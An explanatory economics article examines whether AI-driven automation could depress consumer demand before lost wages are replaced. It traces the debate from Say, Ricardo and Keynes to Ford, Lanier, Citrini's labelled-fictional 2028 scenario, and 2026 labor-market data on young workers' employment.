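# Could automation destroy consumer demand before society finds an answer to lost work?

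## The argument step by step

Automation means using machines or software to do work that people once did for pay. A firm that automates usually spends less on wages. But most households live on wages, and firms sell most of what they make to households, so for about two centuries people have asked who will buy the goods once machines make them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the question back, this time mainly about office workers.

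According to the sequencing argument, people lose their jobs before anything makes up for their lost wages, and in the meantime consumer spending falls and drags the economy down. Someone who accepts this can still be optimistic about the long run, because new industries, very cheap goods, public ownership of AI companies or government payments might eventually leave everybody better off.

Narrow automation is enough for the argument to hold, even without superhuman AI. Narrow automation here means technology that takes over particular tasks or jobs without giving people a new way to earn or live. A program that only answers customer calls would qualify, and so would a far more capable system if firms used it only to cut their payrolls.

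### A small economy

Imagine a town that can make goods worth $1,000 a day when all its workers and machines are busy. That is its *potential output*. Workers earn $600 of this in wages, so the *labor share*, the fraction of income paid for work, is 60%. The people who own the machines get the other $400.

How much the town actually produces depends on how much people buy. *Aggregate demand* is total spending on consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports (sales to outsiders minus purchases from them). This example leaves out government and outsiders for now. The workers spend all $600 they earn. The owners spend $200, half of their income, and put the other $200 into new machines. Total spending is $600 + $200 + $200 = $1,000, which equals what the town can make.

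A household's *marginal propensity to consume*, or MPC, is the share of an extra dollar of income that it spends. Here the MPC is 1 for workers and 0.5 for owners.

Suppose firms now install software that does the work of a third of the staff. The town can make as much as before, but $200 a day that used to be wages is now profit. Workers spend $400, owners spend $300, and investment stays at $200. That adds up to $900. The income hasn't vanished, it has gone to people who spend less of it:

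shortfall = pay shifted × (workers' MPC − owners' MPC) = $200 × (1 − 0.5) = $100

If firms respond to this first round of weak sales by producing less, incomes fall again. With investment stuck at $200, the town's income settles at about $667 a day.

Several changes could close the gap in spending. The owners could invest $300 a day instead of $200. The town could borrow $100 a day and give it to the people who lost their jobs. This is an *income replacement rate* of 50%, which is enough because the owners already spend half of what they gained. Firms could cut prices by a fifth and keep the remaining wages unchanged, so $800 would buy everything the town makes. Or the people without work could find other jobs. The sequencing argument assumes that none of these happens soon enough.

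### Five premises

Written out, it goes like this:

1. Automation removes many jobs quickly.
2. The people who lose their pay do not soon get it back.
3. The people who gain do not spend or invest the difference.
4. Central banks and governments do not fill the gap.
5. New work, cheaper goods, shared ownership and lasting public transfers come later.

Therefore demand falls first.

Each step of the argument is a claim about speed. If firms cut a third of their jobs over forty years, retirement and ordinary job changes absorb much of the loss, but over three years they would absorb far less. People who lose a job usually find another, so the effect on demand depends on whether their savings last through the search and how much the new job pays. Owners will presumably spend or invest their profits eventually, but a factory ordered in 2035 does nothing for sales in 2028. A central bank can cut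 its interest rate in an afternoon, but borrowers take many months to respond, and the speed of legislatures varies widely from year to year.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If owners promptly invest what they save on wages, total spending holds up even while the workers they dismissed suffer. If the government replaces enough of the lost pay, a ten-year wait for new industries hardly affects demand. Showing that AI is taking jobs is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion, though much of the popular discussion stops there.

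The premises overlap, and they also affect each other. A new job restores one worker's income, and millions of new jobs would be the economy-wide remedy in the last premise. Very fast layoffs would frighten politicians into acting, so the more convincing the first premise becomes, the harder it is to believe that governments will do nothing. The effect on investment makes the argument stronger, because owners who see their customers disappearing have less reason to build, which makes an initial fall in spending harder to reverse.

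### The island

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas tells a parable that helps explain when automation hurts demand. Imas credits the idea to Tom Cunningham, who collects forecasts of AI-driven growth.

An island has 100 workers and 10 owners. Everybody lives on fish and coconuts. The owners supply nets and ladders. The workers catch the fish and pick the coconuts, and spend all their wages on the two foods. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

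Then someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishers lose their jobs and start picking coconuts, which still requires people. They keep earning wages, and since fish is now much cheaper, they may live better than before.

Next someone invents a coconut harvester, and there are enough of them to replace every picker. The workers now have no other work to move to. They earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners still want 20 items each, 200 in all, while the machines could produce 10,000. Most of the machines stand idle, and nobody has a reason to build another.

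The technology is much the same at both stages, but by the second the workers have no other work to move to. Partial automation destroys demand only if workers cannot change jobs, and at the first stage the island's fishers can.

However, the example also assumes that the fishers change jobs instantly, and the sequencing argument applies when they can't. Suppose a fisher needs two years to learn to climb a palm tree, or the groves need new ladders that nobody has built yet. Until then, the island has a milder form of the second stage's problem, even though coconut picking still needs people. If the harvester arrives during that time, the fishers will have retrained for a job that no longer exists. The island can therefore get into difficulty without full automation if automation moves faster than its workers can change jobs.

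The ending also depends on some strong assumptions. The owners never want a third good, such as a boat or a song, that a worker could provide. The workers don't fish for one another by hand, presumably because the owners control the water and the trees as well as the nets. Nobody gives coconuts away. Imas himself calls it a big assumption that people will be fully satisfied at some level of consumption, since earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games.

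### Slower growth, slump and collapse

People who argue about this often mean different things by demand "failing". In the town example, automation now raises potential output from $1,000 a day to $1,200.

If production rises to $1,050, the town is richer than before but leaves much of its new capacity unused. This is *slower growth* than the technology allowed. If production falls to $900 and lower interest rates or public spending can restore it, the town is in a *slump*. A *collapse* is a large fall that sustains itself. Lost sales cause layoffs, which reduce sales further, and production stays down after the original shock has passed.

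These need very different evidence. Imas, who points out that macroeconomics is not his field, built a formal model of the parable. He concluded that weak demand could seriously slow AI-driven growth, but that the conditions for the economy to shrink were probably too extreme to hold in practice. One reason is that he expects political pressure for more social insurance, shorter work weeks or a public wealth fund to produce results before growth turns negative. He also looked at the forecasts in Cunningham's collection, which vary widely but are all positive.

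### The 2028 scenario

The best-known recent version of the argument is a piece of fiction, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini (2026) published on February 22, 2026. It is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* attributes it to James van Geelen, the firm's chief executive, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor in Florida. Shah supplied the question and Citrini wrote the memo. Fortune (2026) described van Geelen as the top finance writer on the newsletter platform Substack, which partly explains the memo's audience.

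The memo opens with US unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index 38% below its peak of October 2026. It then goes back to late 2025, when AI tools for writing software improve sharply. In early 2026 companies begin to replace office workers. At first profit margins widen and share prices rise, and companies put the profits into more computing power. By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession. New claims for unemployment benefits then jump to 487,000, and markets crash in November, with losses spreading through private loans and threatening mortgages.

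Citrini's scenario includes all five premises. Job loss is fast, with the whole scenario unfolding over two years. To illustrate pay that doesn't come back, Citrini invents a product manager who earned $180,000 at the software company Salesforce, searches for work for six months and ends up driving for Uber at $45,000, a quarter of her old pay. Thousands of people like her push down wages for existing drivers, and self-driving cars are on course to take over that work too. New jobs appear, but AI makes dozens obsolete for each one.

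In the scenario, high earners live on savings for two or three quarters, so spending figures look fine until well after the damage is done. By Citrini's figures, the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. In the scenario, labor's share of output falls from 56% in 2024 to 46% four years later.

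The government mostly taxes pay, so its receipts run 12% below projections just as more people need help. Congress argues over a "Transition Economy Act", which would send money to displaced workers, and a "Shared AI Prosperity Act", which would give the public a claim on AI profits. Neither has passed. Each side blames something different, but Citrini says the real problem is time. Rate cuts don't help much, because cheaper credit won't make a company rehire a manager whose work an AI agent does for $200 a month.

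The scenario is weakest in its account of where the money goes. Citrini calls the problem "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because every dollar of output in those accounts is somebody's income, and either somebody has bought the goods or a firm is holding them in stock. In the scenario, much of the profit goes into computing power, and the largest cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers. That spending is investment, which counts toward aggregate demand as consumer spending does.

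Citrini gives a partial answer with the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have dropped from $105 million to $90 million. But the extra $15 million for AI is revenue for the AI suppliers, and the $15 million saved is profit for the company's owners. Demand falls only if the suppliers and owners spend less of this money than the dismissed employees did, and invest too little to make up the difference. That could well happen, but Citrini assumes it without saying how much of the money stays unspent.

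It is also unclear which of the three outcomes Citrini has in mind. A "feedback loop with no natural brake" and a labor market with no natural floor both sound like a collapse. Yet near the end of the memo, Citrini writes that "repricing is not the same as collapse" and hopes for a new equilibrium if institutions adapt in time.

All of this is a thought experiment, which Citrini labeled "a scenario, not a prediction". The company events and headlines from 2026 onward are invented, even where the companies are real. The 10.2% figure is also part of the fictional scenario, so it shouldn't be cited as an estimate.

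### How people reacted

Investors read the essay anyway. The social media post that launched it had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. The next day, a Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%, according to CBA's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Shares of some companies in the essay fell further. DoorDash, which loses its delivery business to AI shopping agents in the essay, closed 6.6% lower, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* reported that American Express was down 7.2% and Capital One 8.8% on fears that AI would slow spending by people with high incomes.

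It is hard to say how much of this Citrini caused. President Trump had also raised a new temporary tariff to 15% over the weekend. IBM's 13% drop, the most dramatic of the day, followed news that the AI model Claude could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that, for the first time, a self-published story had perhaps helped push the market down. In any case, a 1% fall is far from pricing in a 38% one. The losses at DoorDash suggest worry about particular business models, while those at the card companies fit the demand story more closely.

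Critics disputed different premises. Axios doubted that companies could shed staff so fast and that Washington would fail to respond aggressively to rising unemployment. It also quoted Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, who assumes by default that a new shock will not be fundamentally different from earlier ones. The journalist Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, thought that a crash caused by too much productivity growth made little sense. The trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

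Perhaps the most useful reply was a parody of sorts, Bloch's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*. It copied the format and kept the premise of abundant machine intelligence, but ended with a boom instead of a crisis. Bloch granted that the pessimistic argument, in which machines replace workers, workers stop spending and the economy contracts, was internally consistent. Since both writers start from the same AI, their disagreement isn't about how capable it is.

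Real unemployment has so far been far below the scenario's figure. It edged down to 4.2% in June 2026, mainly because people left the labor force (KPMG, 2026). It then rose in the last jobs report before the November midterm elections, according to GZERO Media's *Unemployment on the up* (2026). These figures are only weak evidence against the scenario, because in Citrini's timeline the headline unemployment rate is still stable in late 2026 and benefit claims surge the following year.

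### Who else holds the argument

Few people firmly predict the strict version, and even Citrini does not. *AI, Work and the Economy* (Wilsoniumite, 2026) describes a slower version, in which AI has already been displacing work for two to four years, perhaps at a rising pace. If that continues, income may shift from wages to the owners of scarce things such as land, location and power, and some of the jobs lost in the next downturn may never come back. Wilsoniumite considers it plausible, though not certain, that the trigger will be a stock market bust larger and faster than the dot-com crash.

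*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, which Imas discusses alongside his own model, describes another way automation could shrink the economy. Automation lowers wages, so young people save less, and over generations the economy accumulates fewer machines and buildings. Like the sequencing argument, this one begins with lost wages, but it involves no shortage of customers, and a burst of public spending would not fix it.

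The older popular books make a bolder claim. As Imas recounts, Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future* that automation could shrink the economy by leaving most people unable to buy what it produces. Martin Ford wrote in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that once automation has gone far enough, a mass-market economy "must ultimately go into decline", because the people who depend on jobs are the same people who buy the products. Ford's claim is about where the process ends, so refuting it requires showing that some remedy eventually works. That would not refute the sequencing argument, because its defenders can accept that every remedy on the list works, as long as the remedies arrive late.

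## Whether lost wages mean lost spending: the dispute since 1800

Economists have had an answer to this argument for about two hundred years. Suppose a cloth mill saves £10 a week on wages. The owner can spend the £10, buy more machinery with it, or cut the price of cloth, which leaves customers with £10 more for other things. Every sale is somebody's income, so automation may move spending between shops, but total spending should stay the same.

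### Say's law

In *Of the Market for Products*, a chapter of his treatise on political economy, Jean-Baptiste Say made the classic argument that people pay for goods with what they earned by producing other goods, so "it is production which opens a demand for products". A farmer buys plenty of woollen cloth after a good harvest and none after a failed one. Say had been a cotton manufacturer before he taught economics, and he knew that merchants usually complained that making goods is easy and selling them is hard. He thought the opposite was true. He compared money to a public coach because it only carries value from one sale to the next, and he thought it as silly to blame slow sales on a lack of money as on a lack of coaches.

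Economists call this *Say's law*. It allows for a glut of one product, which Say attributed to people making too much of that product or too little of everything else. High profits in trades whose products were scarce would attract workers and capital, and the glut would clear unless some upheaval or a foolish government prevented it.

Say used a footnote to address the case of someone who sells and then doesn't buy. He argued that a miser who buries his money only postpones the purchase, because his heir will dig it up and spend it. That may be true over a lifetime, but the weaver needs a customer this month, and the sequencing argument is about this kind of delay.

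### The general glut

The Swiss economist Sismondi thought industry could produce too much, and pointed to the English goods then flooding foreign markets. Say replied in another footnote that English goods sat unsold in Brazil because Brazil produced too little to pay for them, and because English duties kept out much of what Brazil could offer in return.

Thomas Malthus, better known for his work on population, took Sismondi's side in 1820. He believed that too much income going to people who saved it instead of spending it could cause a *general glut*, an excess of nearly everything at once. The third premise of the sequencing argument is the same claim. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the day, sided with Say, and their view prevailed.

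More than a century later, John Maynard Keynes regretted that outcome in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, but thought Malthus partly responsible for it. Malthus could point to unsold goods and idle workers, but he never explained clearly how demand could fall short. His opponents held that saving was a kind of spending, because savers lend their money to people who spend it. Malthus had no good reply because he could not explain what goes wrong between the saver and the borrower.

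### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo did come to think that machinery could seriously harm workers, though for a different reason. In a chapter added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he admitted that his earlier opinion had been wrong. He had assumed that whatever raised owners' income would also raise the country's total product, out of which workers get their wages, and he now gave an example in which it didn't.

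A capitalist has £20,000. He has £7,000 of it in buildings and tools, and he spends the other £13,000 on a year's wages, which the workers spend on food and necessities from his stores. Each year they produce £15,000 worth of these goods. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to live on, a 10% profit on his £20,000.

One year he has half his workers build a machine. He pays everyone as usual, but at the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of food and necessities. He consumes his usual £2,000, which leaves £5,500 for hiring. He is as rich as before, since £7,000 + £7,500 + £5,500 = £20,000. But the fund that employs labor has fallen by more than half, from £13,000 to £5,500.

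From then on the business produces £7,500 a year instead of £15,000. The owner doesn't mind, because he still gets his £2,000, which buys more once the machine has made goods cheaper.

Nobody in this example has trouble selling anything, because the owner has stopped producing the food that the dismissed workers can no longer buy. Ricardo could therefore accept Say's law and still conclude that workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error". His example only partly supports the sequencing argument. It shows that wages can collapse while owners prosper, but also that a collapse in wages doesn't automatically cause a shortage of customers.

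Ricardo expected the damage to be temporary. Cheaper goods would let the owner save more of his income and use the savings to hire people again. Ricardo wrote that this would happen "soon" but didn't say how many years it would take. In his own example, the owner has to rebuild a fund of £7,500. If he saves £500 a year, a quarter of his profit, that takes fifteen years, ignoring any profit on the new savings. If he saves all of his profit, it takes just under four.

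Ricardo also warned against discouraging machinery, since owners would then take their capital abroad, where it would employ no English workers. He said he had imagined a sudden invention only to make the principle clear. His reassurance about real inventions depends on their coming gradually. He thought they did, and that they mostly affected where people put new savings, so they pulled little capital away from existing jobs.

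### What would put people back to work

Say and Ricardo between them relied on several ways for displaced workers to find new employment, which later economists called compensation effects.

The first is cheaper goods. Before he changed his mind, Ricardo imagined a machine that let the same workers make four times as many stockings when people wanted only twice as many. Some stocking makers would have to leave the trade, but customers would have money left over for other products. This works only if there is enough competition to force prices down and customers spend the savings on something that people still make.

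Owners can also create jobs by reinvesting part of their profits in expansion, but they normally expand only if they expect to sell more. Building the machines takes labor too, as Ricardo pointed out, but a machine that took as much labor to build and maintain as it saved would rarely be worth buying. In his example, building the machine employs half the workforce for one year.

Lower wages are a less pleasant way to restore employment. Ricardo wrote that machinery and labor were in constant competition, and that employers often turned to machines only after wages had risen. Cheap labor therefore slows automation and encourages hiring. But if pay falls by 10%, employers have to employ about 11% more people to keep the total wage bill the same. If employment rises by less than that, workers as a group have less to spend.

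The remaining possibility is new products. Ricardo quoted Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for clothes, furniture and other conveniences has no obvious limit. Imas's island economy fails because its owners never want a third good. For new products to help in a real economy, somebody has to invent them, and people rather than machines have to produce them.

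All of these can work, but they take time. They also depend on one another, because a worker waiting for a new industry to appear has little to spend on the cheaper stockings.

### Keynes on saving

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes blamed the economic troubles of the time on the growing pains of very rapid change. He used "technological unemployment" to mean the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this was temporary and expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century.

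The essay left open why the lost wages shouldn't simply turn up as spending somewhere else. Six years later, in *The General Theory*, Keynes supplied the explanation that Malthus had lacked. As people's incomes rise, they consume more, but not by the full amount of the increase. Somebody else has to buy the rest of what the economy produces, and leaving aside government and foreign trade, that means firms buying new machines and buildings. If N is the number of people employed, then

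investment needed = φ(N) − χ(N)

where φ(N) is the sales revenue that makes it worthwhile for firms to employ those N people, and χ(N) is what households will spend on consumption when that many people have jobs. If investment is smaller than this, firms can't sell enough to justify their payrolls and they lay people off. Say's law, as Keynes understood it, amounts to assuming that investment always fills the gap, however many people have jobs.

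Defenders of the older view argued that when people save more, lenders have more to lend, interest rates fall, and cheaper credit leads firms to build until they have used up all the extra savings. Keynes reported that bankers, civil servants and trained economists all believed some version of this argument.

Keynes objected that saving can reduce investment as well as consumption. When somebody decides not to eat out today, the restaurant loses a sale, and no other business gains a customer, because the diner hasn't booked a table for next year or ordered a pair of boots. The restaurant's owner then has less reason to enlarge the kitchen.

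Interest rates might not fall far enough to make up for this. They depend partly on how much of their wealth savers want to keep as cash instead of lending. Keynes also thought long-term rates had a practical floor, perhaps as high as 2% or 2.5%, because arranging loans costs money and lenders worry about future rates. If the best remaining project would earn 1%, nobody borrows at 2% to build it. Total income then falls until people are too poor to save more than firms want to invest.

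In Keynes's account, rich countries are more exposed to this. They save more at full employment, so they need more investment, but they already have the most profitable machines and buildings. He argued that even a useless project, such as a pyramid, would help, though he hoped a sensible community would build something better. Modern models of slumps keep his assumption that interest rates can fall only so far, but the unspent saving in them need not come from automation.

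### Ten units of wages

In a simple example, an economy produces 100 units a year. Households buy 80, and firms buy the other 20 as machines and buildings. Firms then replace some workers with new software, which shifts 10 units of income from wages to profit. Those workers used to spend all 10, and they have no savings or benefits. Whether total spending falls depends on what the owners do with the extra profit.

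| What owners do with the 10 | Bought by households | Bought as machines and buildings | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spend it | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Invest it | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Hoard it | 70 | 20 | 90 |

If the owners spend the money, Say is right. Different people eat the dinners, and the cooks stay busy.

If owners invest the money in new equipment, total demand also holds up this year. But the new equipment will let the economy produce more than 100 next year, and somebody will have to buy the extra output. An owner who buys existing shares instead only passes the money to the seller, who faces the same choice.

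If they hoard it, firms are left with 10 units of unsold goods and cut production, which reduces incomes again. If each unit of lost income reduces spending by half a unit, the total fall is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which adds up to 20. Output settles at 80, although the economy could still produce 100. Money deposited in a bank has the same effect as hoarded cash unless the bank lends it to someone who spends it.

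Real owners do some of each. If they spend 4 units and invest 3, the initial shortfall in demand is 3 rather than 10. Since Keynes, economists have disagreed about how large that shortfall is and how long it lasts.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum warning that computers and self-regulating machines were breaking the link between jobs and income. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who noted that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so". They called the change "cybernation". (The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.)

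The committee described a downward spiral in demand. People without work receive only minimal incomes, so they become "minimum consumers". Firms then don't produce the goods these people would have bought, so other workers lose their jobs and spending falls again. The committee also thought that military and space programs, which made up 10% of national output, were hiding how bad the situation already was.

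Its evidence looked strong at the time. Unemployment had been at or above 5.5% throughout the 1960s, and the committee estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. It credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It predicted that as computers spread into services, "no significant job creation will take place in the private sector in coming years."

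The committee's main remedy was an adequate income for every family as a right. Since that would take time, it also proposed public works, housing and 100,000 additional teachers a year for the transition. It suggested using government licenses to control the speed of automation. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, disagreed with the transition plan because they expected machines to take the new jobs too.

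Two weeks before the memorandum, in *Letter to the President of the Senate*, Johnson (1964) had proposed a national commission on automation, citing lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty".

The prediction about private jobs was badly wrong. American private employers added roughly nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and unemployment fell to 3.5%. The private economy did not recover entirely on its own, since a large tax cut and then the Vietnam War raised demand. But the committee had treated the unemployment of the early 1960s as a sign that machines were making people unnecessary, when much of it came from an ordinary slump, and firms hired people once there was enough spending.

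### Leontief, Ford and Lanier

In the early 1980s the Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Farms needed fewer horses once they had tractors, and eventually none, and he expected human labor to lose its importance in a similar way. His comparison addresses displacement but not demand, since horses never bought what farms produced. US employment then rose from about 100 million people in 1983 to about 137 million in 2000.

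Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, centers his argument on demand in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He asks the reader to picture consumers as lights floating through a tunnel, with brighter lights for people with more purchasing power. He then imagines automating perhaps 40% or half of ordinary jobs and assumes that the workers who lose them cannot find others. At first the owners' lights grow brighter. Then firms notice that they have fewer customers, cut more jobs to survive, and lose more customers, until even the owners' lights begin to dim.

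To show why rich buyers can't replace ordinary ones, Ford imagines someone who must sell as many $50 phones as possible in an hour, either to Bill Gates and Warren Buffett or to a thousand average people. The thousand are obviously the better choice, but the example concerns demand for phones, not total demand. If each of the thousand bought a phone, they would spend $50,000. If the two billionaires spend $50,000 on boats instead, phone makers lose and boatbuilders gain, but total spending is the same.

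The economist Robin Hanson made essentially this objection. If labor gets a smaller share of income, he argued, owners get a larger one, and producers can sell them what they want. Martin Ford (2009), in *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, replied that the shares didn't matter because total production could fall. He described a scenario in which unemployment passes 15% and then 20%, people hoard cash and stop paying their mortgages, and consumption and investment fall together. The recession then under way did show, as he said, that production could fall, but it had begun with bad mortgages and a banking crisis, as Ford acknowledged in his book.

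Ford's better answer, which he gave in an online comment, was that firms invest only when they expect people to buy the final product, so investment can't replace consumers indefinitely. Keynes's restaurant example makes the same point. Ford also thought spending might fall well before most of the jobs did, because people who expected to lose work permanently at some unknown date would save as if for early retirement. Tax cuts wouldn't help much if people saved those too. Very advanced manufacturing might one day make goods almost free, but he expected it to arrive after the automation of routine jobs, too late to solve the problem. Even then, people would still have to pay for housing and health care.

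Jaron Lanier's *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) raised the same worry about customers that Imas later took up. Its best-known example compared the photography company Kodak, which had once employed more than 140,000 people, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion. A fair comparison would also count everyone whose work Instagram relied on, such as the people who made phones and ran networks. Lanier wanted companies to pay people for the data they supply.

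In 2009 Ford thought automation was already close to making sustained growth difficult. He listed signs to watch for over the next 10 to 20 years, including worse prospects for college graduates and lasting unemployment at nearly every level of education. He also wrote that if his forecast failed, he had most likely got the timing wrong. But the United States then grew without interruption for more than ten years, and unemployment fell from 10% to 3.5% before the pandemic.

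That concession seriously weakens the book as support for the sequencing argument. In *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, Ford (2025) called the book "quite prescient" and warned that the effect on jobs could come sooner and more suddenly than people expect. His original twenty-year period ends in 2029.

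## How fast AI is displacing workers

The sequencing argument depends on automation removing many jobs quickly, which hasn't happened so far in the United States. Employers there are laying off few people and hiring few, and the clearest losses are among workers in their early twenties. Economists disagree about whether AI caused those losses and whether they will spread.

### The latest jobs figures

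US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, with 6.9 million people looking for work, according to government figures reproduced in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its estimate of October's gain to 144,000 jobs, from the 165,000 reported in November by PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026), and its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000. Employers therefore added an average of 47,000 jobs a month from September to November.

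Economists had trouble explaining how jobs and unemployment could both fall, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). The two figures come from different surveys, one of employers and one of households, so they can be inconsistent for a while. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Prices rose 3.8% in the year to October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), while average hourly pay rose 3.0% in the year to November. An hour's work therefore bought slightly less than a year before, which can weaken consumer spending even without automation.

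The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 job cuts announced by employers in November 2026, 71% more than in October, but the total for the first eleven months was 692,510, down 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of that decline came from government, where announced cuts fell by 92% from a very high level. Without government, the total still fell by more than a fifth.

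Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November, over 16 times as many as in October. The total for the year was 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Even if AI caused all 142,393 cuts, it eliminated fewer than one job in a thousand, since about 165 million Americans have jobs.

Some of the announced cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Still, Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, told reporters that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, more than in any other month on record.

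### Why companies blame AI

A company's own explanation of its layoffs is weak evidence of what caused them. Suppose a software firm hired too many people a few years ago, its sales are now disappointing, and it is spending heavily on AI. It can truthfully tell investors that it is "reorganizing around AI", even if it would have dismissed the same people anyway. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) calls this practice "AI washing" and notes that share prices often rise after such announcements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, has acknowledged that technology executives engage in it. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, describes such claims as "the kind of thing investors want to hear."

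AI can also cause layoffs without doing anybody's work. According to CFO Brew, some companies lay off people in one part of the business to free up money for AI in another. These workers lose their pay just as they would if AI had taken over their jobs, but the number of layoffs depends on the AI budget and is a poor measure of how many jobs the software can do.

Layoff announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who quit. If a fifth of its staff leave each year and it hires nobody, it will be down to about half its size in three years without any layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

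### Evidence from the whole workforce

Researchers get around this problem by comparing occupations. They score each one's *exposure*, roughly how much of its work AI can do or already does, and then check whether highly exposed occupations have fared worse than others since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The best-known tracker of AI's effect on jobs comes from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, which worked with the Brookings Institution. If AI were displacing many people, the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI should fall, and unemployed people should increasingly come from those jobs. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported that the researchers found neither. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had started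 before AI was in wide use. The lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in its analysis of October 14, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This method misses people who never get a first job, since a new graduate has no previous occupation to record. Unemployment insurance data have a similar gap. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims to follow AI-related job loss in California, but people who have never worked usually can't make a claim.

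Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, tried to improve the exposure score by adding data on how people use Anthropic's own AI, because what AI could do in theory may be far from what people do with it. A task counts fully if people hand it over to the AI, half if they only use the AI as an assistant, and zero if AI can't do it. They too found no clear decline in exposed occupations.

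Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, repeated Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment comparison using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Unemployment in the exposed occupations had risen by 0.21 percentage points relative to the others. The margin of error ran from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.58, so the data are consistent with both no effect and a rise of half a point.

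### Young workers

The strongest sign of displacement comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data through June 2026 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, covering millions of workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The November 2025 version, with data through September 2025, put the gap at 16%.

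Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of displacement across the whole economy. Employers reduced employment mostly by hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do their tasks for them, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps workers.

The 19% is a relative figure, and it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If an exposed and an unexposed group of occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the exposed group to the other, the groups then employ 90 and 110. The exposed group is now 18% smaller than the other, but everyone still has a job. Meng and Chen point out that such moves can enlarge the measured decline. Whether a would-be programmer is unemployed or works as an electrician matters a great deal for consumer demand.

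It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap persisted when the researchers left out technology firms or allowed for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they controlled for education, part of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap was larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and early, and do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Meng and Chen add that similar gaps opened during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, when AI could not have been responsible.

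According to Meng and Chen, Tucker (2026) found a 12.4% decline among 22- to 24-year-olds through mid-2025, in an analysis by state and detailed industry. Tucker attributed up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy. That would leave a decline of at least 9%, which AI may or may not explain.

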